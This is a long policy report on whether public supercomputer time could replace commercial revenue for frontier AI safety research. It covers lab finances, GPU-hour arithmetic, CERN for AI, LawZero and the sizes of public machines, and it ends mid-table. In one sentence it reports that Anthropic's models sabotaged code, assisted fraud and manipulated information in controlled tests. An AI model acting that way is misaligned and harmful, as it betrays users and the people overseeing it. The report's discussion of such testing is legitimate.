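# Public supercomputer time as a substitute for commercial revenue in frontier AI safety work

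## What a lab's revenue pays for and what public compute provides

Public compute is computing time that a government owns or pays for and provides to outside users free or below cost. Physicists and climate scientists have used it for decades. More recently, governments have bought machines built around AI chips and opened them to AI researchers and companies. AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Labs that do this research on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, mostly pay for it by selling those models to customers. If a government supplied the computing, a lab might be able to do the research without the customers.

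Anthropic's history explains the appeal of replacing commercial revenue with public compute. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company began in 2021 when its founders broke away from OpenAI, worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They trained their own frontier models so that they could study them. Training now costs billions of dollars a year, and the Claude models have become the company's main source of income. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. It is still a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's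 long-term benefit.

A duty to balance still allows considerable commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Market pressure can also affect how a lab trains a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, thinks it likely that OpenAI passed up a larger training run for GPT-5 because it would have taken more time. Some of the pressure comes from suppliers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

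Labs do not always give in to commercial pressure. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that selling and safety go together, since businesses want models they can understand and control (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025).

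### Where the money goes

A frontier lab spends money on research experiments, the final training run for each released model, and inference, which is running a trained model for customers or its own staff. It also pays for staff, data and security. No lab publishes a breakdown in exactly these categories, but the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come fairly close.

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI differ in reliability. Anthropic reported its own figures in the prospectus for its share sale, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that those for 2026 are unaudited. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's compute by use, but had to estimate two of the line items. The one staff cost, from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock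 Costs In Focus*, covers only pay in shares. OpenAI has not filed its accounts publicly. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 figures, which TechSpot reported in part, come from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron revealed and the Financial Times verified.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $13.07 billion |
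| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Free access for users | at most $640 million (estimate) | no separate figure |
| Research and training | at least $5.93 billion, compute only, with internal use of Claude (estimate) | $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft |
| Staff | $2.2 billion in shares; cash pay not included | no separate figure |
| Data and security | no separate figure | no separate figure |
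| Operating loss | $693 million | $20.92 billion |
| Reported by | Tom's Hardware, NDTV Profit, Rijo | TechSpot, Cape Fear Advisors |

The two columns cover different periods and their line items do not match exactly, so they are a poor guide to which company is better run. In both, developing models costs far more than serving them. Anthropic's total bill for compute, the capacity used to train, study or run AI models, was $7.33 billion in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $18.8 billion, or 55% of $34.5 billion, based on figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

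Revenue has grown even faster at Anthropic. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to the company's filing as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The comparable figure for OpenAI is much less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that one unnamed source told Reuters OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion, with $70 billion projected by the end of the year, and that OpenAI declined to comment.

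Neither company discloses how its research compute divides between experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024. It started from press reports of the company's total compute spending, then estimated what the final runs of the models OpenAI released or published from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 would have cost at cloud prices. Those runs came to less than half of the research compute, and the rest went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their finances. These are estimates built on several assumptions, but the pattern appears at all three companies. A government that gave a lab only enough computer time for one final run would therefore cover the smaller part of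 the compute the lab needs to develop a model, although public discussion tends to focus on the price of a single run.

Staff is the only remaining cost with even a partial figure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Epoch AI's comparison of AI companies' spending divides it into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, which presumably includes data and security. Security also takes time, as with the model that Anthropic delayed.

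A lab with no customers would avoid some of these costs. It would not pay to serve Claude to businesses, nor would it pay for the partner fees and marketing that, based on Tom's Hardware's percentages, took about another $3 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. It would still pay for staff and for research compute, which came to at least $5.9 billion in six months, or about $12 billion a year. This is roughly what Anthropic would cost to run without its commercial business, but it probably overstates the need, because some of the research and internal use serves the products. Plenty of useful safety work costs far less, but the figure is the right order of magnitude for a proposal that a government cover a frontier lab's computing.

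### Why money is easier to use than computing time

Computing time from a government is in-kind support, a service that the recipient cannot turn into cash. A billion dollars' worth of it is therefore worth less to a lab than a billion dollars of revenue, as Anthropic's accounts illustrate.

A lab can save unspent money for later, but a grant of computing time usually has an end date, and hours that a team has not used by then are lost. At the end of September 2026 Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile. Most of this is investors' money rather than saved revenue, but the company can carry either into the next quarter. If a safety team stops for two months to fix a bug in its experiment, it may lose granted hours but would still have its unspent cash.

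A lab can also move its revenue between uses. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus quoted by Tom's Hardware, so it can shift chips from customers to research and back. It can also buy more when it runs short. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at a price well above that of its multi-year contracts. Rijo quotes the company as saying that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third mainly because of this purchase and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. A research group whose public award proves half as large as it needed would generally have to apply again and wait, and a group with spare hours cannot use them to hire another engineer.

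A company can also borrow against money it expects to earn. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including its credit line, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which implies that it could borrow roughly $15 billion on top of what it held. It has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The company does not have that much money, but suppliers build for it because they expect its sales to continue. No bank would lend against a block of supercomputer time, because the borrower is not allowed to sell it.

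Borrowing on this scale reduces the flexibility that makes revenue attractive. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, whereas donated computing time creates no such debt. To recoup all it has promised to spend, Anthropic needs annual revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. A lab in that position can still choose what to study, but it cannot easily reduce its sales.

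An award of computing hours also holds its value when prices rise. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that rental prices for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months of 2026, and that one startup lost its place in the queue to a bigger customer who offered three times the price. The writer works for io.net, which sells computing time, and so has an interest in describing the market as broken. Still, neither problem would have affected a researcher with a guaranteed award of hours, while a cash grant would have bought about a third less computing time.

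### The units of public compute

Most public programmes award time in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour. The same TechRadar article gives the example of a British company that needs 500 chips for eight weeks, or 672,000 GPU hours. When Britain's Sovereign AI Fund offered compute to startups, applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, equivalent to about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year.

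The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. An Nvidia H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format that Epoch AI uses for its estimates, so an hour at full speed would yield about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

No real run goes at full speed. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves: at a utilisation of 25%, that H800 would deliver about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. Epoch assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error, it assumes only 5% to 20%, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers. The conversion from hours to training is then

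FLOP = GPU hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

If the company's 672,000 GPU hours were on H800s, they would provide between 3.6 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training. A team with good engineers gets more than twice as much training from the same award as a team without them. The type of chip also matters, so two programmes that advertise the same number of GPU hours may offer quite different amounts of compute.

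An allocation is a fixed amount of computing time awarded to one project for a fixed period, for example 200,000 GPU hours that a university group must use within six months. A compute credit is a prepaid voucher for a provider's computing service or AI models, such as $10,000 to spend on one cloud company's machines or on queries to one lab's model. Credits are a little closer to money, since the holder can usually choose among the provider's services, but they can't be used to pay salaries.

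### Three kinds of frontier safety work

Frontier safety work is research on making frontier models safe, whether by the lab that trains them or by outsiders. It includes jobs that need very different amounts of compute, so public compute might be enough for one and far too little for another.

The most demanding job is training a frontier model to study it. Whoever trains the model chooses the data, can inspect every intermediate version, and can change the training to test whether a dangerous behaviour goes away. Some behaviours may also appear only in the most capable models. This job requires paying the full research bill described above, including experiments, and paying it repeatedly, because a model stays at the frontier for only months. With OpenAI's compute budget tripling in a year, a public award that was adequate in 2025 would have been far too small in 2026.

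Researchers can also train smaller models for controlled experiments. They might train two models the same way, except that only one sees examples of deceptive behaviour, then compare how they act. Five hundred chips for eight weeks would be ample for many such experiments. However, the results may not hold for larger models, and more computing time spent on small models would not settle whether they do.

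Other work consists of testing and examining existing models. This includes Anthropic's controlled tests, in which, according to Reuters, its models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information, as well as attempts to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The computing is largely inference, and access to the models is often a bigger obstacle than computing time. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with enough GPU hours can run the model and examine its internals. If the weights are secret, a supercomputer is no help, and an outside researcher needs credits to query the model or the developer's permission to look more closely.

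Four public programmes offer a way to check this against practice. The National AI Research Resource, led by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers in the United States computing time, data and models contributed by federal agencies and private companies. The US Department of Energy runs supercomputers at its national laboratories. In November 2025 it began the Genesis Mission to join those machines and the laboratories' data into one platform for science with AI. The British government gives researchers and companies time on its AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools European Union and national money to buy supercomputers. It also supports a network of AI factories, centres that offer computing time and technical help to researchers, startups and other small and medium-sized enterprises.

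## Three views on whether public compute can replace revenue

Hardly anyone has proposed that a government give a lab computing time in exchange for the lab giving up its customers. Some campaigners and researchers come close by calling for a publicly funded institution that could work at the frontier without having to sell anything. American officials and legislators mostly want public compute to let more people do research while companies go on building the largest models. The frontier labs and some of their critics doubt that public compute is the answer. The labs say they need private capital, while these critics think a public resource would strengthen the big technology companies.

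### Replacing revenue

The case for replacing revenue with public compute is that compute takes more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses, governments already buy very large computers, and a lab that gets its compute free has much less reason to sell. A lab without customers also has no product to release before a rival does. Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that OpenAI and its imitators put their business models together hastily, partly "to fund growing compute costs" and partly to keep investors content. If he is right, the products exist largely to pay for compute. But he also thinks the prospect of profit mattered to OpenAI from the beginning, in which case free compute would have removed only part of the motive.

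LAION, a German association known for a dataset used to train image generators, made an early version of the proposal. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build an "international, publicly funded, open-source supercomputing research facility" with at least 100,000 AI chips. Experts from the research community would run it, and democratically elected institutions would oversee it. The facility would publish its models and open their training data to researchers. They could then find out exactly what a model had learned, which they cannot do when a company only lets them query a model over the internet.

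The planned facility would contain safety labs with graded security levels, like those of biology labs that handle dangerous organisms. These labs would have their own publicly funded compute, and experts there would study risky developments and design countermeasures. Schuhmann and colleagues did not want society to depend on the goodwill of companies "often driven by short-term profit interests".

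Schuhmann and colleagues, however, called slowing AI down "understandable but untenable", because they expected companies and governments to carry on in secret while public researchers lost the ability to check their work. A widely publicised open letter had just called for a moratorium on AI research, and Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presents the petition as an alternative. They also expected small businesses to adapt the facility's models for their own use. The petition gathered 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as failed.

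The idea had more success in Brussels under the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues worked out a detailed version in *CERN for AI*, a report for the think tank International Center for Future Generations. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe and reliable. They see this as a scientific problem, so regulation alone will not solve it, and the EU "cannot gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies" to solve it either. They therefore want a public institution with trustworthy AI as its core mission, which would pursue several lines of research at once in case some fail.

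Juijn and colleagues ask for €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year, to give the institution competitive compute. Anthropic appears to spend about as much on research compute. This is the only proposal for replacing revenue with a budget of the right order of magnitude. But it dates from when xAI had just switched on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and OpenAI alone has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

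The institution would gather its researchers in a single talent hub and run one to five separate computing sites. Juijn and colleagues did not think existing European machines had enough computing power. They counted about 32,000 AI chips across the eight EuroHPC supercomputers, most of them older or weaker models, against Microsoft's reported target of 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Adjusting for chip quality, they estimated a roughly hundredfold gap. In a later article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Pataki and Reddel warn that this might be Europe's last chance to catch up, and that catching up will cost more the longer the EU waits.

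That warning weakens the argument that a lab without customers has no reason to race. Juijn and colleagues want the institution to improve Europe's economy and security as well as to make AI trustworthy, and they would accept money from private companies after careful screening. Without a sales target, its researchers might feel less pressure to release products, but governments could still press them to match American and Chinese models quickly.

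LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is the closest to a working example. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would give reliable, evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes it could also act as a check on other companies' models. Bengio told the Financial Times that he doubts commercial labs such as OpenAI will keep to their original mission, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

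LawZero began with nearly $30 million from donors. In July 2026 it announced that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the main parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). In September the governments of Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero plans to spend the money on more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada, which the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C will provide (LawZero, 2026).

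LawZero has therefore managed without a product to sell, but its main public support is money, some of which it will spend on compute from private suppliers. It may have had little choice, because Canada only began taking applications to build its own large public AI supercomputer in April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). LawZero also does not show that a nonprofit can afford to work at the frontier, since the whole C$300 million would pay for about a week of Anthropic's research compute. LawZero might need far less compute than Anthropic because it is trying a different design, Scientist AI, but it is still developing that design and has not yet tested this at full scale.

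The best reply to the replacement view comes from Bas and Acelas, two researchers who would like public compute to do more for safety. Their paper *Compute for Good* (2024) examined whether the EuroHPC machines could help European companies train frontier models, and concluded that they probably could not, mainly because the machines were too small. JUPITER, the German machine that was the largest then in development, would have about 24,000 chips. By their calculation, xAI's reported cluster had four times JUPITER's peak speed, a cluster that Microsoft was reportedly planning with Oracle would have 17 times, and all the chips that Meta expected to hold by the end of 2024 would have 25 times. Even with JUPITER to itself for several months, a company might have trained a weaker model than its rivals.

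It would also have struggled to get exclusive use of the machine. EuroHPC's access route for AI and data-intensive projects offered at most 20% of the time on its AI machines, shared among all successful applicants. Bas and Acelas thought EuroHPC was unlikely to change this arrangement much, because its purpose is to serve many users. They added that the most prominent European developers had little need for public machines, because Mistral AI already used Microsoft's and Aleph Alpha had built a data centre with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

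These objections are not equally strong against a nonprofit safety lab. The last one hardly applies to a lab without a rich partner, and governments could rewrite the rules on sharing, since they wrote them. The objection about size is much harder to answer because companies keep buying more chips. LAION asked for 100,000 chips in March 2023, and about eighteen months later xAI reportedly had that many in a single cluster. Still, Bas and Acelas were judging the machines that Europe had or was about to have, and a new institution with €30 billion to spend would be in a different position. They suggest using the EuroHPC AI factories as a pilot for a CERN for AI.

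### Widening who can do research

Other supporters of public compute accept that it will not reach the frontier. In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, then acting head of computer science at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), told a public meeting that at the very highest end there will be computing the agency is "priced out" of, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wanted the NSF to give a broad range of researchers access to computing "one level down", because she expected new and disruptive ideas to come from there.

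She said that researchers do not need the most powerful machines, but that they have to be "in shooting distance" of them. Otherwise there is no path from testing an idea to using it on a large scale. Suppose a university group finds an internal sign that a small model is about to deceive its user. A frontier lab has little reason to adopt this detection method until someone has shown that it works on a model reasonably close to the lab's own. If the group can run that test on public compute, it can contribute to frontier safety even if it has no prospect of training a frontier model.

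Members of Congress have made a broader case for the same kind of support. The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would give the National AI Research Resource a permanent basis in law. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* quotes three of the 2026 version's four Senate sponsors. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, wants to open up access to AI and "rein in its potential harms". Todd Young, a Republican, argues that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China". Cory Booker, a Democrat, points to the "steep financial costs" of AI research and wants to ensure that a few large companies do not shape its future alone. The fourth sponsor is Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer lead a companion bill in the House.

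None of the three quoted senators suggests that public compute could free a frontier lab from depending on customers. Safety is one of several aims, and a researcher who used the resource to build a better crop-disease detector would satisfy most of them. However, the bill could matter a good deal to researchers who test existing models, because besides computing time it would provide structured access to AI models, as well as testbeds in a joint project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency.

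Universities were making a similar argument before chatbots made AI a popular subject in Congress. In 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI led 22 universities in a campaign for a national research cloud, which would give researchers computing power and government datasets. The institute's *National Research Cloud* describes the aim as democratising AI research, education and innovation.

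Bas and Acelas apply the argument to safety more directly. They argue that leading labs can pursue only a few lines of work at a time, and so concentrate on making their models more capable and on a handful of safety projects. This leaves exploratory safety research short of resources, which public compute could provide. They recommend two modest changes. EuroHPC should lower the minimum amount of compute a project can apply for, since a high minimum excludes small studies. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models, should also have a pool of compute to use at its own discretion for evaluating frontier systems. They also note that academics often struggle to use very large amounts of compute productively. If they are right, many medium-sized awards could produce more safety research than one very large one.

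The best reply to all this is that Zegura's own condition, staying within shooting distance, gets harder to meet as the leading lab adds compute. A public programme with a third of the lab's compute would have only a ninth a year later if the lab tripled its compute and the programme added none. Cheaper chips would help the programme, but they would help the lab too. Zegura accepts that the NSF could do less good if it is priced out further.

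More chips would not solve the second difficulty. Outside researchers may discover that a model is dangerous, but the company that owns it still decides whether to retrain it, delay it or sell it, under the same commercial pressure as before. Public compute of this kind could improve what everyone knows about frontier models without changing their developers' incentives. Its supporters can fairly reply that they never promised to change those incentives, but a supplement does not solve the problem for someone who worries mainly about the product race.

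### Why the labs turned to private capital

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and tried to do without investors. Its explanation of why it stopped is the clearest statement of the opposing view. OpenAI (2024) released a timeline during its dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders. According to the timeline, OpenAI's research had convinced it by early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for compute to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That summer, OpenAI's leaders and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company.

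OpenAI (2019) expected to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. It said it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise this much and still serve its mission, so in March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and everything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

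This was an argument for private capital, not for revenue. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it was concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. If it had kept relying on investors without seeking customers, it would have shown that a frontier lab could stay out of the product race without government help.

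In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which also became its exclusive cloud provider. Vanian (2019) wrote in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that this was "merely petty cash" beside what the lab would need. At the time, commercial success was something for OpenAI to think about later. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this ensures that the company's "mission and commercial success advance together". Supporters of replacement can reasonably cite this history as evidence for their diagnosis, because a lab that took private money for compute soon had to earn a great deal of revenue.

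OpenAI's defenders would say that it had no alternative. A speaker in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a recording from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, concedes that it would be preferable in a sense if OpenAI could remain a nonprofit until its mission was complete. But he says that large neural networks "need the compute, end of story", and that data centres cost too much for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit that long.

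If Anthropic's Dario Amodei is right that business customers push a lab towards safer models, a lab that gave up those customers would face less commercial pressure but would also lose that push towards safety. It could also learn less about how its models fail, because few failures come to light until many people use a model for real work. The argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as invented figures in a financial report. It is weaker for a model that behaves well in ordinary use and is dangerous only in rare circumstances, since a buyer can't easily tell it from a safe one.

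The best reply to the labs is that they have shown they needed more money than ordinary philanthropy could provide, but not that it had to come from investors or customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have considered government funding very early. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that from 2017 he repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarises the article, Altman replied "I've heard things" when asked for a source. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* adds that the officials found no evidence of such a project. The story depends heavily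 on what an unnamed official remembered years later, so it is weak evidence about Altman's motives. If it is accurate, though, OpenAI sought public money at about the time it was deciding that it needed a for-profit company.

In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had discussed government loan guarantees for chip factories but not for data centres (The Star, *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*, 2025). According to The Decoder, he also said that if OpenAI failed, the market should deal with it, not the government. But in a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) described the company's "overt requests for taxpayer support" and asked him to commit that it would not seek an open-ended bailout. Altman had also offered the government a share of the company in early 2025, according to CNBC, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent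 government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

In all these accounts OpenAI wanted money, guarantees or a partnership. None mentions a request for time on a government computer, which would have been less useful to it. The sums involved have also grown since 2017, when a government could have covered "billions of dollars" over several years without much strain. EuroHPC's entire budget for 2021 to 2027 was about €7 billion, including €2.1 billion for AI, according to Bas and Acelas. OpenAI now plans to spend several times that entire budget in one year. The labs' argument may have been weak when they first made it and become stronger because of what they went on to build.

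### The objection that cloud companies would benefit

Some people who distrust the labs also oppose public compute. When the US government asked for advice on a National AI Research Resource, the AI Now Institute and the research institute Data & Society (2021), which also studies the social effects of technology, urged it to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that in the short or medium term, the government could obtain enough computing only by licensing it from the large technology companies. Public money would then go to the firms whose dominance it was supposed to reduce, and richer firms would be harder to regulate.

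Besides money, they were concerned that cloud companies own the software and research environments that come with the chips. These affect which questions researchers ask and how they try to answer them. A student who learned to do AI research on Amazon's or Google's systems would tend to keep doing research that suits those systems.

AI Now and Data & Society cited the resource's supporters as evidence. A former Google chief executive chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which backed the idea, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission recommended partnerships with private companies to avoid the cost of setting up a government data centre. John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford institute that campaigned for the resource, had told the journal Science that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake"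 because it would be obsolete within a few years.

The two institutes wanted the money spent instead on scholarships for under-represented students and on research by lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups into the social effects of AI, much of which needs little computing. They also asked the government to pause the resource until it addressed their privacy concerns, according to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. The pilot went ahead, and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical of its goals in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

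Governments own Isambard-AI, the Department of Energy's supercomputers and, in partnership, the EuroHPC machines, and researchers can use these without renting anything from Amazon or Microsoft. The critics were therefore too confident when they wrote that in the short or medium term there was "no plausible path" to a resource that did not depend on the technology industry's platforms. Their criticism does apply to the part of the American resource that private companies contribute. Publicly owned machines also still depend on chip suppliers. Bas and Acelas's comparison of clusters lists Nvidia chips in JUPITER as well as in xAI's and Meta's machines. Nvidia has also provided LawZero with computing and is one of its financial backers.

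AI Now and Data & Society were writing mostly about discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage, and much research on those subjects depends more on staff than on chips. Their alternative is less persuasive for frontier safety work. With a generous fellowship, a historian can study how a company made its decisions, but researchers have to run the company's model to find out what is happening inside it.

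### Findings that would favour each view

The dispute about size is the easiest to test. To replace revenue, a government would have to provide one lab with something like the $12 billion a year that Anthropic appears to spend on research compute, and increase that amount as the frontier advanced. A single award on that scale, renewed for several years, would be strong evidence that public compute can replace revenue. Much less compute would support Zegura's view, provided public machines could train models large enough for the results to hold at the frontier, or run the most capable published models. If public machines fall further behind every year until they can do neither, the labs' view will be better supported.

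Rules on permitted use could prevent public compute from replacing revenue even where a machine is large enough. A frontier lab needs a large part of a machine for months, and it may need to keep a dangerous model's weights secret, which would conflict with a plan like LAION's to publish the models. The programme would also need to restrict sales, because otherwise it would be subsidising the lab's products. If a government has ever given one nonprofit most of a supercomputer to train a general-purpose model, supporters of replacement have a precedent. Many smaller awards to safety researchers would fit the supplementary view, and a record with almost no safety work would count against both views.

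The views also differ over costs that computing time cannot cover, above all staff. LawZero aimed to grow to more than 200 people (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*), and OpenAI said in 2019 that it needed to raise billions partly for talented people as well as compute. Juijn and colleagues report that Google DeepMind offers top researchers millions of dollars in shares, and that more than 13% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe leave for the United States. Replacing revenue with public compute would look more realistic if safety groups with free compute and modest grants kept their researchers for years. If these groups lose researchers to the labs, or leave computing hours unused because they cannot afford engineers, money is the main constraint and the case for private capital is stronger.

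The hardest disagreement to settle is about dependence on the state. LawZero wanted protection from governments as well as markets, and two governments are now major funders. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the arrangement as a way to build AI safely and "on Canadian terms". American support is uncertain. President Trump revoked the order under which the Biden administration launched the research resource, although an NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running. Evidence that governments had cancelled awards for political reasons, or steered recipients away from unwelcome research, would strengthen the case for labs earning their own income. But governments can also restrict labs that have revenue. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, and American export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline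 worldwide for most of June, according to Tom's Hardware. The disagreement therefore depends on how much extra control a government gains when it also owns the computer.

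## The size of public machines against the size of frontier training

The size of public machines affects whether they could replace a lab's revenue and whether they could meet Zegura's more modest aim of keeping outside researchers from falling too far behind the labs. Every machine in the four public programmes is smaller than the largest sites frontier labs use, but the gap varies widely. Isambard-AI has about half a percent of the capacity of the largest private site, while the largest machine planned for the US Department of Energy would have nearly a quarter.

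### The machines

Isambard-AI has 5,448 AI chips. Its first phase has 42 nodes (servers) and its second has 1,320, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips, according to Gilham's *Going fast*, a talk from the Bristol centre that runs the machine. Britain's AI Research Resource also includes Zenith, at Cambridge, which opened to early users in August 2026. Zenith has eight AMD chips in each node, but the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* gives no total. Sunrise, another British machine of the same design, has 672 of these chips (UKAEA, *SUNRISE*). Zenith is part of a £36 million government investment in Cambridge's computing (insideHPC, *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge*, 2026). By comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March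 2025, cost $7 billion.

In Europe, JUPITER has about 24,000 chips by Bas and Acelas's count. The largest AI factories should have around 25,000 each, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). The EU also plans several "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips and costing €4–5 billion, but as of March 2026 it had not chosen the sites.

The largest American plans are for Argonne National Laboratory. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promises 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a machine called Equinox and 100,000 in one called Solstice. Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but Solstice had no date when the plans came out, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist,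 could not tell who was paying for Solstice, where it would be built or what research it was for. Until those details are known, Solstice is weak evidence of how much computing the government can offer.

These machines use different chips, so Epoch AI converts their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. A GH200 contains one H100-type processor and counts as one. Epoch counts a Blackwell chip as about two and a half.

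| Machine or site | AI chips | Status | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | in service | about 8 MW (estimate) |
| Zenith | AMD MI355X, no total given | early access since August 2026 | no figure |
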